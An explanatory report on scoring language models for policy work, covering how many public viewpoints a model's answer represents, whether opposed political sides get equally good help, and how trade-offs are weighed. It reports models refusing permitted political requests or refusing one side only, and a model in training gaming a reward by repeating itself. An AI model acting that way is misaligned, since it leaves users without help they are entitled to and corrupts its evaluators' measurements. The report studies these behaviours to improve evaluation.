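A program then grouped people who had voted in similar ways, and each group counted as one view. The method comes from Polis, a tool for large online consultations. For each question, the program uses the number of groups that separates the voters most clearly. Participants' votes, rather than a language model, therefore determine which statements belong together. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* instead extracts the perspectives from text by people and models.

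The groups were distinct, but their views overlapped considerably. On average, people agreed with 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from outside it.

A response counts as representing a view if the people who hold that view give it an average rating of at least 4, where 4 means "mostly represented". If four people rate a response 5, 4, 4 and 3, the average is 4 and the view counts as represented. With ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 3, the average is 3.75, and the response gets the same credit for that view as if all four had rated it 1, which is none.

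### How the models scored

The eight models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which their developers have since replaced. These are the scores, statistically adjusted for question difficulty, along with three reference points that Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated.

| Response | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Represents one view per question | 0.169 | – |
| Represents only the largest group's view | – | 0.524 |
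| The eight models | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43–0.53 |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

In the pooled row, a view counts as represented if any of the eight answers represented it. Nearly a third of the views were still missing from all eight.

Seven of the eight models had lower weighted coverage than a hypothetical response that satisfied only the largest group on every question. The eighth, DeepSeek V3, beat that baseline by less than 0.01. By this test, models often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether the same response represents them.

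The threshold makes this more likely to matter for large groups. A view held by one person is covered if that person gives a rating of 4. If the 36 or so people who wanted stricter gun laws had split evenly between ratings of 3 and 4, their average would have been 3.5 and their view would not have counted as covered.

The ranking of the models means little. Only Gemma 3-27B's coverage score differed reliably from the average, and it was lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9 and describe the rankings as stable. The top three stayed the same, but a typical change of threshold reversed the order of about 5 of the 28 pairs of models.

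The choice of questions had a larger effect. Forty-five of the 60 came from PRISM, a collection of questions from the public, and include whether there are aliens and whether soulmates are real. The other 15 were on political issues such as tariffs, the death penalty and student debt. DeepSeek V3 had the highest coverage on the PRISM questions (0.49) and the lowest on the political ones (0.22). On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage (0.36), but it came second to last on PRISM. It had also come first in an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which used 100 people and 30 questions.

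Coverage on the political questions, which ran from 0.22 to 0.36, is therefore the score to use when choosing a model for policy work, rather than the headline score. But fifteen questions is a small sample, and none of them is about local transport.

### Which views should count

Someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Poole-Dayan and colleagues mostly leave that decision to the participants, and their program could create a group with only one member.

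The results on gay conversion therapy show how this affects the score. The program found 13 views. Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented two of them, for a coverage of 0.15, but its weighted coverage was 0.82. The published figures fit a total of 61 participants, 50 of whom held those two views, which would leave one person for each of the other 11 views. The response therefore scored very low for leaving out 11 people, although it represented the views of more than four fifths of the participants. One person in 61 is hardly a "significant swath" of the population, so the score does not match the definition it is meant to implement.

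A sample of 60 can also miss views that matter. If 2 per cent of a city's workers start before the first bus, the chance that 60 randomly chosen workers include none of them is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30 per cent. The list of positions would then omit the position of a care worker who cannot avoid the charge, and a memo that ignored care workers could still score 1. A survey of only the city's residents would also exclude people who drive in from outside.

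Weighting by prevalence doesn't solve this problem, because neither version of the score includes how much the people who hold a position stand to lose. A memo that leaves out a view held by 4 per cent of people has only 0.04 deducted from its score, even if those people would lose the most.

An evaluator could list every position held by some minimum share of respondents, such as 5 per cent, and then add the positions of smaller groups that the charge would affect severely. Both steps are judgements that some people will dispute. Publishing the list before collecting the models' answers at least lets them see which positions the score leaves out.

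Scoring is also difficult when a popular position rests on a factual mistake. Suppose a fifth of respondents oppose the charge because they think motorcycles would have to pay, but the by-law exempts them. Their view is in the Overton window if the test is popular support. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly defined window can lead to false balance, where a response presents a weak claim as equal to a strong one. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A memo could report that many people object for this reason and add that the by-law exempts motorcycles. A grader can then give credit for including the position and check the exemption against the by-law.

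### Invented and duplicated views

A model that lists enough positions will eventually hit most of those on the evaluator's list. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a second measure:

validity = (number of views in the response that are also on the list) ÷ (number of views in the response)

Suppose a consultation on the congestion charge finds six positions, and two models write memos about them.

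| Position | Share of respondents | Memo 1 | Memo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce the charge and repair the roads | 22% | Yes | Yes |
| Introduce the charge and cut bus fares | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Introduce it, but exempt workers who have no bus | 14% | No | Yes |
| Reject it, because shops would lose trade | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Reject it, because drivers already pay for the roads | 12% | No | Yes |
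| Wait until there are more buses | 4% | No | No |

Memo 1 describes three positions, all of them on the list. Its coverage is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, its weighted coverage is 0.70 and its validity is 1. Memo 2 describes the five positions marked in the table and five more that no respondent holds, such as charging only tourists. Its coverage is 0.83 and its weighted coverage is 0.96, but its validity is 0.5. A councillor who reads Memo 2 will learn about more of the real positions but won't know which of the ten are real.

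Validity scores can also be wrong, because the list may omit a real position if the consultation did not reach the people who hold it. Before marking a position as invented, the evaluator should ask some of the people likely to hold it.

Duplicates can distort the scores too. If the evaluator splits "cut bus fares" into "cut fares for everyone" and "cut fares for poorer passengers", and Memo 1 mentions both, its coverage rises from 3 ÷ 6 (0.50) to 4 ÷ 7 (0.57), even though nobody's opinion has changed. Graders need to merge positions that differ only in wording, both in the list and in the response.

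In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models with an automatic reward for matching perspectives on a reference list and a smaller reward for making each perspective distinct. When they removed the distinctness reward, models could earn points by repeating themselves, and one model's answers kept getting longer during training. The extra length added repetition rather than more views. On a separate test with five reference perspectives per question, that model scored 53.9 for coverage, compared with 54.6 for the version trained with both rewards.

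Rewarding distinctness too heavily can also reduce coverage. When Fu and colleagues gave distinctness the same weight as coverage, the coverage score on that test fell to 43.7.

### Telling one position from another

Merging duplicates assumes that graders can tell when two passages express the same position. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 762 opinions about 100 controversial topics, taken from Kialo, a website that organises debates into arguments for and against. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion in five ways, borrowing details and style from Reddit comments, to produce 3,810 short arguments.

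In the counting task, a model must count the different opinions in a passage that combines several of these arguments. One passage had eight arguments but only four opinions, since four of the arguments were versions of the claim that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. The best of the 12 models, QwQ-32B, was right 36.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 29.2 per cent of the time. Nie and colleagues examined the 47 passages that every model got wrong. About 72 per cent of the answers were too high and 25 per cent were too low, so the models mostly mistook differences in wording for differences in opinion.

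People gave the right number only 44 per cent of the time. Their answers were off by an average of 1.01 opinions, slightly more than those of GPT-4o-mini (0.94). All the models are old, so newer ones may well do better, but the human result suggests that the number of opinions in a text isn't very definite. Whether "shops would lose trade" and "the high street would die" are one objection or two depends on how finely someone divides them.

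Matching an argument to an opinion on a list was much easier. The best model chose the right opinion 85.4 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for people. Most errors came from confusing similar opinions on the same side. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge should therefore give it a finished list of positions and ask whether the memo includes each one, rather than ask how many positions the memo contains.

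In a third task, models had to identify which side a mixed passage favoured overall. In 20 of the 34 passages that every model got wrong, the writer conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. Policy memos often contain sentences like "although some shops may lose customers, the charge would speed up deliveries", so a judge that makes this mistake could record support for the charge as opposition to it.

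### Being included and feeling represented

OvertonBench participants rated whole responses, so a response can include a participant's view and still get a low rating. For example, a driver who opposes the charge might give a 2 to a memo that explains the drivers' case fairly in one paragraph and the other side's case in three, because the driver doesn't feel represented by the memo as a whole.

Fu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their own models on OvertonBench, using a language model to predict the participants' ratings. This judge's original instructions, as they describe them, were to decide whether one user would feel that the entire response represents their view. They point out that this often favours a response that takes one side over a response that sets out several. They changed the instructions so that the judge decides whether the response contains at least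 one clear perspective that matches the user's opinion, and they acknowledge that this changes what the test measures. The change also suits their models, which they had trained to write answers with several perspectives.

Under the changed instructions, GPT-5.4 had the highest overall coverage in their comparison, at 0.44. On the political questions it scored 0.38, slightly below a small Llama model they had trained (0.39). These figures can't be compared with those from the human study, because the judge and the definition differ. They may also understate what GPT-5.4 can do. It was prompted for "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", but an economic viewpoint on gun control is not a position on gun control. GPT-5.4 might have scored higher if it had been prompted for the positions people hold.

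A response scores 1 on gun control only if people who want stricter laws and people who oppose them all feel mostly represented by it. Nobody has shown that such a response exists, and the pooled score of 0.687 does not show it because it combines eight separate answers. Seven of the eight models represented none of the six views on gun control. They may have left the views out, or they may have described both sides and satisfied neither. Both would score zero, but only leaving the views out would be a failure in a briefing. An evaluator could learn more by having a skilled analyst answer each question and scoring those answers with the same test.

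For a council memo, inclusion is the better measure, because councillors need to know what the shopkeepers think and the memo doesn't have to take their side. But a grader who only checks for inclusion may accept a caricature. One way to avoid this is to show each group only the passage about its own position and ask whether the passage is accurate. Drivers would then judge the account of their case without reacting to the paragraphs about buses.

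### When the user has already taken a side

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) score answers with a method called PluralEval. It breaks people's comments in online discussions into non-overlapping claims, then checks how many of those claims a model's answer includes, without having to ask people whether they feel represented. The researchers found that models cover fewer of the competing views when users reveal their own opinion, as people often do when they ask for advice.

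The discussions are roughly 1,200 Reddit threads. One peer reviewer objected that the method mostly records whether a view is present, not how common it is, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues replied that the method would work with other sources and agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit. The area chair, who summarised the reviews, also asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic.

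These objections are good reasons not to treat the Reddit claims as an accurate picture of public opinion. They matter less for the finding about users' beliefs, which comes from comparing answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion, all scored against the same list.

To repeat the test for the congestion charge, the evaluator asks for a summary of the main positions three times: once with no personal details, once from a user who says "I own a shop in the centre and I'm against this", and once from a user who says "I cycle to work and I can't wait". All three summaries should include the same positions. If the shopkeeper's version leaves out the case for cheaper bus fares, the model has withheld the arguments the shopkeeper is least likely to have heard. If the shopkeeper instead asks for the best case against the charge, a one-sided answer is fine.

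### Coverage and perceived slant

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with Model Slant, a separate study in which Americans judged the political lean of pairs of answers. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, so models that represented more views tended to seem more slanted, and a test of one quality can't stand in for a test of the other.

The correlation of −0.41 is weak evidence of a trade-off, because it comes from only seven models and 15 questions. With seven data points, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. One model, o4-mini, may also account for much of the result, since it had the highest coverage of the seven and was the second most slanted on the Model Slant leaderboard.

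Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. The correlation between coverage and perceived slant may also arise partly because they measure coverage by asking people whether they feel represented. On gun control and climate policy, o4-mini satisfied the largest groups, which wanted stricter gun laws and more regulation of emissions. An answer that leans towards a popular position could earn high ratings from the people who hold it and also strike readers as slanted. If so, the correlation might shrink in a test of whether the answer includes each position.

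Coverage cannot replace a test of whether a model treats opposed sides alike. A memo could include all six positions on the congestion charge but give each supporter's argument a full paragraph and each opponent's a single dismissive line. Its coverage by inclusion would be 1, even though it clearly favored the charge. Conversely, a memo that said only "there are strong feelings on both sides" would treat the sides alike but not tell the council what those feelings are.

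## Scoring whether opposed political sides are treated alike

Unequal treatment is easy to see within a single memo, but harder when a model writes for one side at a time. A cycling group might ask for the case for a congestion charge and get two well-argued pages, while a shopkeepers' association asks for the case against it and gets two pages of caveats. Neither group sees the other's memo, and there is no answer key for how good the case against the charge should be.

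An evaluator can send both requests to the same model and score the difference between the responses. Because the responses are compared with each other, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the charge is a good idea. The score measures even-handedness, which means helping equally well with equivalent requests from opposed sides.

An older approach is to give the model a political questionnaire and place its answers on a scale from left to right. The result depends heavily on the questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on two sets of Swiss questions. On Smartvote, a questionnaire for voters, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On questions from popular votes, their agreement shifted to parties of the centre and centre-right. Neither result shows how well a model would help a user with opposing views.

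### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. Anthropic published it while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), so the company had an obvious interest in the result. It also released the prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test.

The test combines each of 150 topics from American politics, such as police reform and abortion, with each of nine types of task, giving 1,350 pairs of requests. A model might have to write a persuasive essay for each side, tell a funny story that makes each side's point, or explain what research supports each position.

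In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of responses by choosing one of three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on originality, and explanations on thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of more than about one half.

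even-handedness = (pairs judged similarly helpful) ÷ (all pairs)

The grader also rates each response separately on two scales from 1 to 5. One, called opposing perspectives, measures how much the response acknowledges counterarguments and uncertainty. The other measures refusals. A response that does the task but adds a warning does not count as a refusal.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 only 66. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46 per cent of responses, and Llama 4 refused most often, in 9 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

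The comparison was slightly uneven because Claude ran with its system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, and Claude's includes an instruction to be balanced on political questions. This may explain part of Claude's lead over GPT-5, though Gemini came first without a system prompt.

Claude was also grading itself, so Anthropic repeated the grading on a sample with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85 per cent. These figures overstate how reliable the grading is, because most pairs are even-handed and two graders who nearly always call pairs even-handed will nearly always agree. The kappa of 0.55 for GPT-5 and Claude implies that chance alone would have produced about 82 per cent agreement. If the human graders called pairs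 even-handed about as often, their 85 per cent agreement was barely better than chance.

The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses when one said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, while Claude marked such pairs as failures. Claude's grading is more useful for policy work, because someone who asks for arguments and is told only that the issue is complex has not received equal help.

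A bigger weakness is that the even-handedness score has no direction. A score of 94 per cent means that the model failed on 81 of the 1,350 pairs. It could have favoured the left on all 81, or favoured each side about equally often, and the score would be the same. The evaluator can publish a second figure alongside it:

lean = (pairs where side 1 got better help − pairs where side 2 did) ÷ (all pairs)

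The lean is 6 per cent if all 81 failures favour side 1, but close to zero if they split 41 to 40. The figures for caveats and refusals also need to be broken down by side, because an average over both sides hides which side got more of them.

### OpenAI's test of single responses

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, scores each response alone. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. On the border, for example, one charged question complains of "racist border militarization" and another says that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5, grades the responses for five faults:

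- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones.

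That last result is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative questions differ in more than political slant. In the mildly slanted versions of the border question, the liberal one asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, and the conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Good answers to a question about motives and a question about costs would differ even if the model favoured neither side.

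Scoring single responses has the advantage of catching faults that the responses to both sides share. A model that flatters cyclists and shopkeepers equally would pass a paired test, but OpenAI's grader would mark down both responses for amplifying the user's stance.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 10 per cent of the political ones.

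### Equal help in unequal language

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's pairs to test newer models. They reported even-handedness of 91 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 53 for Grok 4.3. Grok 4 scored 96 in the original test, but Anthropic ran it with its system prompt and used Claude as the grader, whereas Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5. The gap therefore does not prove that Grok 4.3 is much more biased than Grok 4.

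Phan and colleagues also built their own test, because a model can help both sides and still describe them differently. They asked models to argue for and against each subject in 50 pairs from opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of criticisms of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam, offering to criticise particular doctrines or movements instead. GPT-5.5 also graded the responses. It rated how helpful each one was and compared the tone and framing of each pair using a list of 38 techniques, such as quoting only the evidence that suits one side.

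| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | Similar tone and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The scores for tone and framing are much lower than those for even-handedness, partly because the subjects in each pair differ. Obama and Reagan had different records, so accurate criticisms of the two need not match. Pairing a request for the case for a proposal with a request for the case against it, as Anthropic often does, avoids some of this problem.

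Phan and colleagues call the last column "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages separate ratings and does not measure consistency. A model that helped fully with every left-wing request and not at all with any right-wing one would score 50 per cent, the same as one that half-helped with every request.

The last two rows show what happened when Phan and colleagues trained a small model on roughly 1,000 prompts. For the prompts about tone, they multiplied a mark for balance by a mark for helpfulness:

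reward = balance × helpfulness

An unhelpful response therefore scored zero, however balanced it was. Adding the two marks would have let the model gain points by hedging. The improvement on Anthropic's pairs is the most informative result, because those prompts differ substantially from the training prompts.

Instructions alone helped less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models' responses to opposed political sides became more similar in tone and framing, but helpfulness fell by about as much.

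### Refusing both sides

A model that refuses both sides equally can look fair, as a study of international conflicts shows. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits a hostile act against another, then swapped the countries' names and changed nothing else, so the legal analysis should stay the same. Seven open-weight models had to classify the act under international law, rate how serious it was, defend the aggressor and defend the target.

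An LLM judge compared each pair of responses on five dimensions: loaded language, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards and the assignment of responsibility. It scored each dimension from 0 (no inconsistency) to 3, for a maximum total of 15.

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score on countries in conflict or tension, at 2.87, and Qwen3.5-122B had the highest, at 4.96. GPT-OSS-120B often refused both versions of a scenario, and it refused one but not the other in only 3.8 per cent of pairs. Because two refusals look alike, Abboud and colleagues say that its low score partly reflects consistent refusals rather than equally helpful answers.

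Qwen3.5-122B had the opposite problem. In 22.3 per cent of pairs it rejected the premise of the scenario for only one of the two countries, for example by calling the events factually wrong. Its score fell to 3.56 without the pairs with refusals, and to 3.27 without those with rejected premises. Readers need the full score to judge whether a model will answer at all, and the lower figures to compare the quality of its analysis.

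A model that refuses to discuss the congestion charge with either cyclists or shopkeepers is even-handed but unhelpful. The simplest remedy is to publish three figures: the share of pairs in which the model answered both requests, the share in which it answered only one, and how even-handed it was when it answered both.

Refusals do not always affect the score much, however. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's pairs to test Llama-3.1-8B before and after training it on partisan articles. The original model was even-handed on 82 per cent of pairs and refused about 9 per cent of requests. Even if all its refusals had come in matching pairs, they would account for only about 9 of those 82 points. After ordinary training on the partisan articles, even-handedness fell to 49.8 per cent. Because the researchers had deliberately made the training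 data biased, this fall is good evidence that the test measures something real.

### How much difference is normal?

Two responses from the same model always differ somewhat, even when politics is not involved. Abboud and colleagues therefore added control pairs of fictional countries and of countries with no notable recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and subtracted the control score from the score for countries in conflict or tension.

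Subtracting the control scores considerably changes how the models compare. GPT-OSS-20B scored 4.53 on the main pairs, close to the worst models, but 3.75 on the controls. The difference was only 0.78, so most of its inconsistency was unrelated to the countries' relations. For Qwen3.5-122B the difference was 2.11. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, mainly in their use of loaded language and how they assigned responsibility. The depth of their arguments varied almost as much for the controls as for the main pairs.

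Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, found an even larger effect of wording. They had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten neutral ones, each from a different prompt. They trained a program to tell the model's own "for" passages from its "against" passages, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between the two. This showed whether a model's supposedly neutral writing leaned towards its "for" or "against" passages.

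About 88 per cent of the variation came from differences between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute these differences to the wording of the prompts, because the split was the same when they removed the randomness from the models' output. Language accounted for 62 per cent of the remaining variation, or roughly 7 per cent of the total, and the choice of model for 12 per cent of the remainder, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the total. If a council compares two models using one wording of one question, the difference it finds will mostly reflect the wording.

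The language effect also depended on the topic, so no language was more conservative or more liberal on every topic. The researchers used only one translation of their prompts, and another might have produced a somewhat different pattern. Still, a city that publishes in Welsh and English, say, should run its tests in both.

Amayuelas and colleagues separately graded 12,318 pairs with a method like Anthropic's. The judge rated 14.5 per cent of them uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. Among the uneven pairs, it favoured the passage supporting the position 11.5 times as often as the passage opposing it. It therefore favoured the supporting passage in about 13.3 per cent of all pairs and the opposing passage in 1.2 per cent, a lean of about 12 percentage points that the overall score of 85.5 per cent does not show. Two other judges produced the same direction and topics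 but different levels, and even-handedness scores for the same passages ranged from 86 to 97 per cent across the three judges. A score of 90 in one study and 95 in another may therefore differ only because the studies used different judges.

### Arguing for both sides or keeping one view

A model can score well on a paired test of even-handedness by arguing equally well for whichever side the prompt favors, as a good speechwriter can. The same behavior can fail some other benchmarks, which test whether a model keeps its recommendation when asked a leading question, as a good adviser should.

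Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, took about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and its twin asks why it believes that they are a necessary part of development. A judge rates the agreement between the two responses from −2 to 2, and the benchmark converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100:

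consistency = (average rating + 2) × 25

A model scores about 0 if it supports both claims and about 100 if it supports one and rejects the other. It also scores 100 if it refuses both prompts, and 50 if it refuses only one.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. Claude 3.5 Haiku came first with 69, although it refused both prompts in 15 per cent of pairs and one prompt in another 30 per cent. Its refusals did not directly put it first, because it still scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4 when pairs with refusals are excluded, averaging about 71 to Sonnet 4's 69.

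The GPT-5 result is not necessarily a fault in policy work. A user who writes "explain why you believe" may want an argument, and GPT-5 supplied one for each side. The request should make clear whether the model is meant to argue for a side or give advice. For requests like "Write the strongest case against the charge", the evaluator should check that both sides get equally good cases. For requests like "Should the city introduce the charge?", the conclusion should be the same whether the user adds "surely it should" or "surely it shouldn't". Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can score high while holding values that many people find undesirable, so this test cannot show whether the advice is good.

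An adviser should still change a recommendation when someone presents better evidence. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, measured how much arguments change a model's position. They asked nine models for a position on some or all of 107 American controversies from Britannica's ProCon website, then asked again after supplying arguments that were all on one side, split three to one, or evenly balanced.

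The models, all from 2025 or earlier, changed their positions a great deal depending on the arguments in the prompt. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. Adding one argument in favour cut its opposition to 6.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83 per cent of the time, but stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

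Triedman and Shmatikov do not say whether a model should shift its position more or less. Their overall score, which runs from 0 to 100, would be a poor target because changing sides after balanced arguments earns the most points. A model that always supports a proposal at first, changes its mind when most of the arguments are against it, and otherwise keeps its position would be behaving sensibly but would score only 33. To score 100, it would also have to turn against the proposal after reading arguments in favour.

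Comparing the two directions is more useful. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. Three arguments for removal and one against raised its support for removal by 43 points, to 93 per cent, while three against and one for raised its opposition by only 9 points, to 59 per cent. The arguments for removal may have been stronger, but a gap this large is worth investigating with arguments that people on both sides rate as equally good.

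Tests that pair left with right also miss disputes within one camp, which are the subject of Dmitry Nikolaev's *HARDCHOICES* (July 2026). The congestion charge could easily divide people who vote for the same party, such as an environmental campaigner who wants it and a trade union official who opposes it on behalf of care workers. An evaluator should pair people who disagree about the proposal, whether or not they belong to different parties.

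### When the evidence favours one side

Evidence is rarely equally strong on both sides, as with the twin arguments about traffic and shops, but paired tests assume that both requests should get equally good responses. A model may therefore score low because it is honest about the evidence rather than because it is biased, and it could raise its score by leaving out good studies or exaggerating weak ones.

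In the climate change findings of *Clash of Languages*, the judge rated the model's help as better for passages supporting environmental policies than for passages opposing them. The difference may come partly from bias and partly from the evidence on climate change. Someone can oppose a particular policy because of its cost without denying that the climate is changing, so an evaluator would have to read the passages to see which claims the model had hedged.

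The evaluator can reduce this problem by pairing requests about values instead of facts. A reasonable pair would be "argue that it is fair to charge everyone who drives into the centre" and "argue that it is unfair". Pairing "argue that traffic will fall" with "argue that it won't" is reasonable only if both requests come with the same file of invented evidence, equally strong for both sides. Without such a file, a grader should check factual claims against the real evidence and compare only what should be equal: whether the model did the task, how respectfully it described each side's aims, and whether it demanded the same standard of proof.

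### Is neutrality possible?

A more basic objection is that nobody can define the neutral response these tests seem to aim for. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that political neutrality is impossible in theory, because what seems neutral to one person may seem biased to another, and because a moderate opinion is itself a political position. Charging drivers half the proposed fee, for example, is still a policy with its own winners and losers. Fisher and colleagues (2025) also argue that full neutrality is impossible, and propose ways to approximate it.

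The objection is strong against methods that define balance as a midpoint. Phan and colleagues rewarded responses that fell halfway between a left-wing and a right-wing example written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini wrote a mild left-wing example and an extreme right-wing one, the midpoint would lean right. They acknowledge this risk, and that the midpoint may not be the position most people would agree on.

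The objection that no memo can be neutral is weaker against paired tests, which only compare two responses. Two memos can be equally thorough and respectful even if neither is neutral. Neutrality is still an issue when choosing the pairs. A test that contrasts "introduce the charge" with "reject it" leaves out residents who want free buses first. Anthropic gave all 150 topics equal weight, and weighting them by how much voters care could change the score.

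Another approximation is to ask people on each side whether they approve of the response. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats neutrality as balanced approval and uses 20 American issues, each with a position for and a position against. By this measure, a response on the congestion charge would be balanced if the charge's supporters and opponents approved of the response at similar rates. The evaluator should report the rates as well as the gap, because a memo approved by 20 per cent of each side is just as balanced as one approved by 80 per cent of each side.

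People's impressions can also differ from what a paired test finds. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still seem left-leaning when someone asks an ordinary question, which has no opposing version to compare it with.

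### Swapping who makes the proposal

Much policy advice starts with an ordinary question, such as "is this proposal any good?" The evaluator can create a pair of prompts from it by changing who made the proposal, as *Poli-Bias* does with countries. For example, a Labour councillor proposes a congestion charge in one version and a Conservative does in the other. The by-law, traffic data and budget are identical, so the assessment should be the same, including its estimates, list of risks and recommendation.

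The evaluator could write 20 proposals in five wordings each, which gives 100 pairs, because one topic with one wording would not be enough. Removing the party names before grading would keep the grader from favouring one. As a control, the model would assess the same proposals from two invented councillors with no party. If the recommendation changes in 14 of the party pairs and 11 of the control pairs, only about 3 changes in 100 are likely to be due to party, and a difference that small could be chance in a sample of this size. If it changes in 40 party pairs and 11 control pairs, party is affecting the recommendations, which is a problem for the council, and the direction of the changes will show which party's proposals are treated more leniently.

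A model could pass this test and still give bad advice, by inventing the same traffic count for both councillors or by overlooking the care worker in both memos. Even-handedness is worth reporting next to the scores for accuracy, argument and coverage, but a high score for it should not make up for a low score on any of those. Failing the test is more serious, because a council that serves people of every party should not use a model whose assessment of a by-law depends on who proposed it.

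## Scoring how a model weighs trade-offs

A model can treat Labour and Conservative councillors exactly alike and still favour one group of residents in every memo it writes for them. For example, if it adds up gains in pounds regardless of who receives them, a gain to a rich household counts the same as an equal gain to a poor one. That choice has no single correct answer, but a grader can check whether it is explicit in the memo and whether the calculations based on it are correct.

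### How a value can change the answer

Suppose an analyst has estimated how spending the revenue from the congestion charge on road maintenance (option A) or bus fare subsidies (option B) would affect two groups, after counting the charges they pay. Option A leaves households on twice the median income £40 million better off and households on half the median income £10 million worse off. Option B leaves each group £10 million better off. Simply adding the two effects gives a total gain of £30 million for A and £20 million for B, so A ranks higher.

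The analyst could instead apply distributional weights:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^η

The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. If η is 0, an extra pound counts the same at every income. If η is 1, it counts twice as much for a household on half the median income as for one on the median, and half as much for a household on twice the median.

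HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending proposals, uses an η of 1.3. That gives the poorer group a weight of about 2.46 and the richer group a weight of about 0.41. Option A's score is 40 times the richer group's weight minus 10 times the poorer group's, or about −8.4 with unrounded weights. Option B scores 28.7.

| η | Option A (£m, weighted) | Option B (£m, weighted) | Better option |
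|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | A |
| 0.29 | 20.4 | 20.4 | Neither |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | B |
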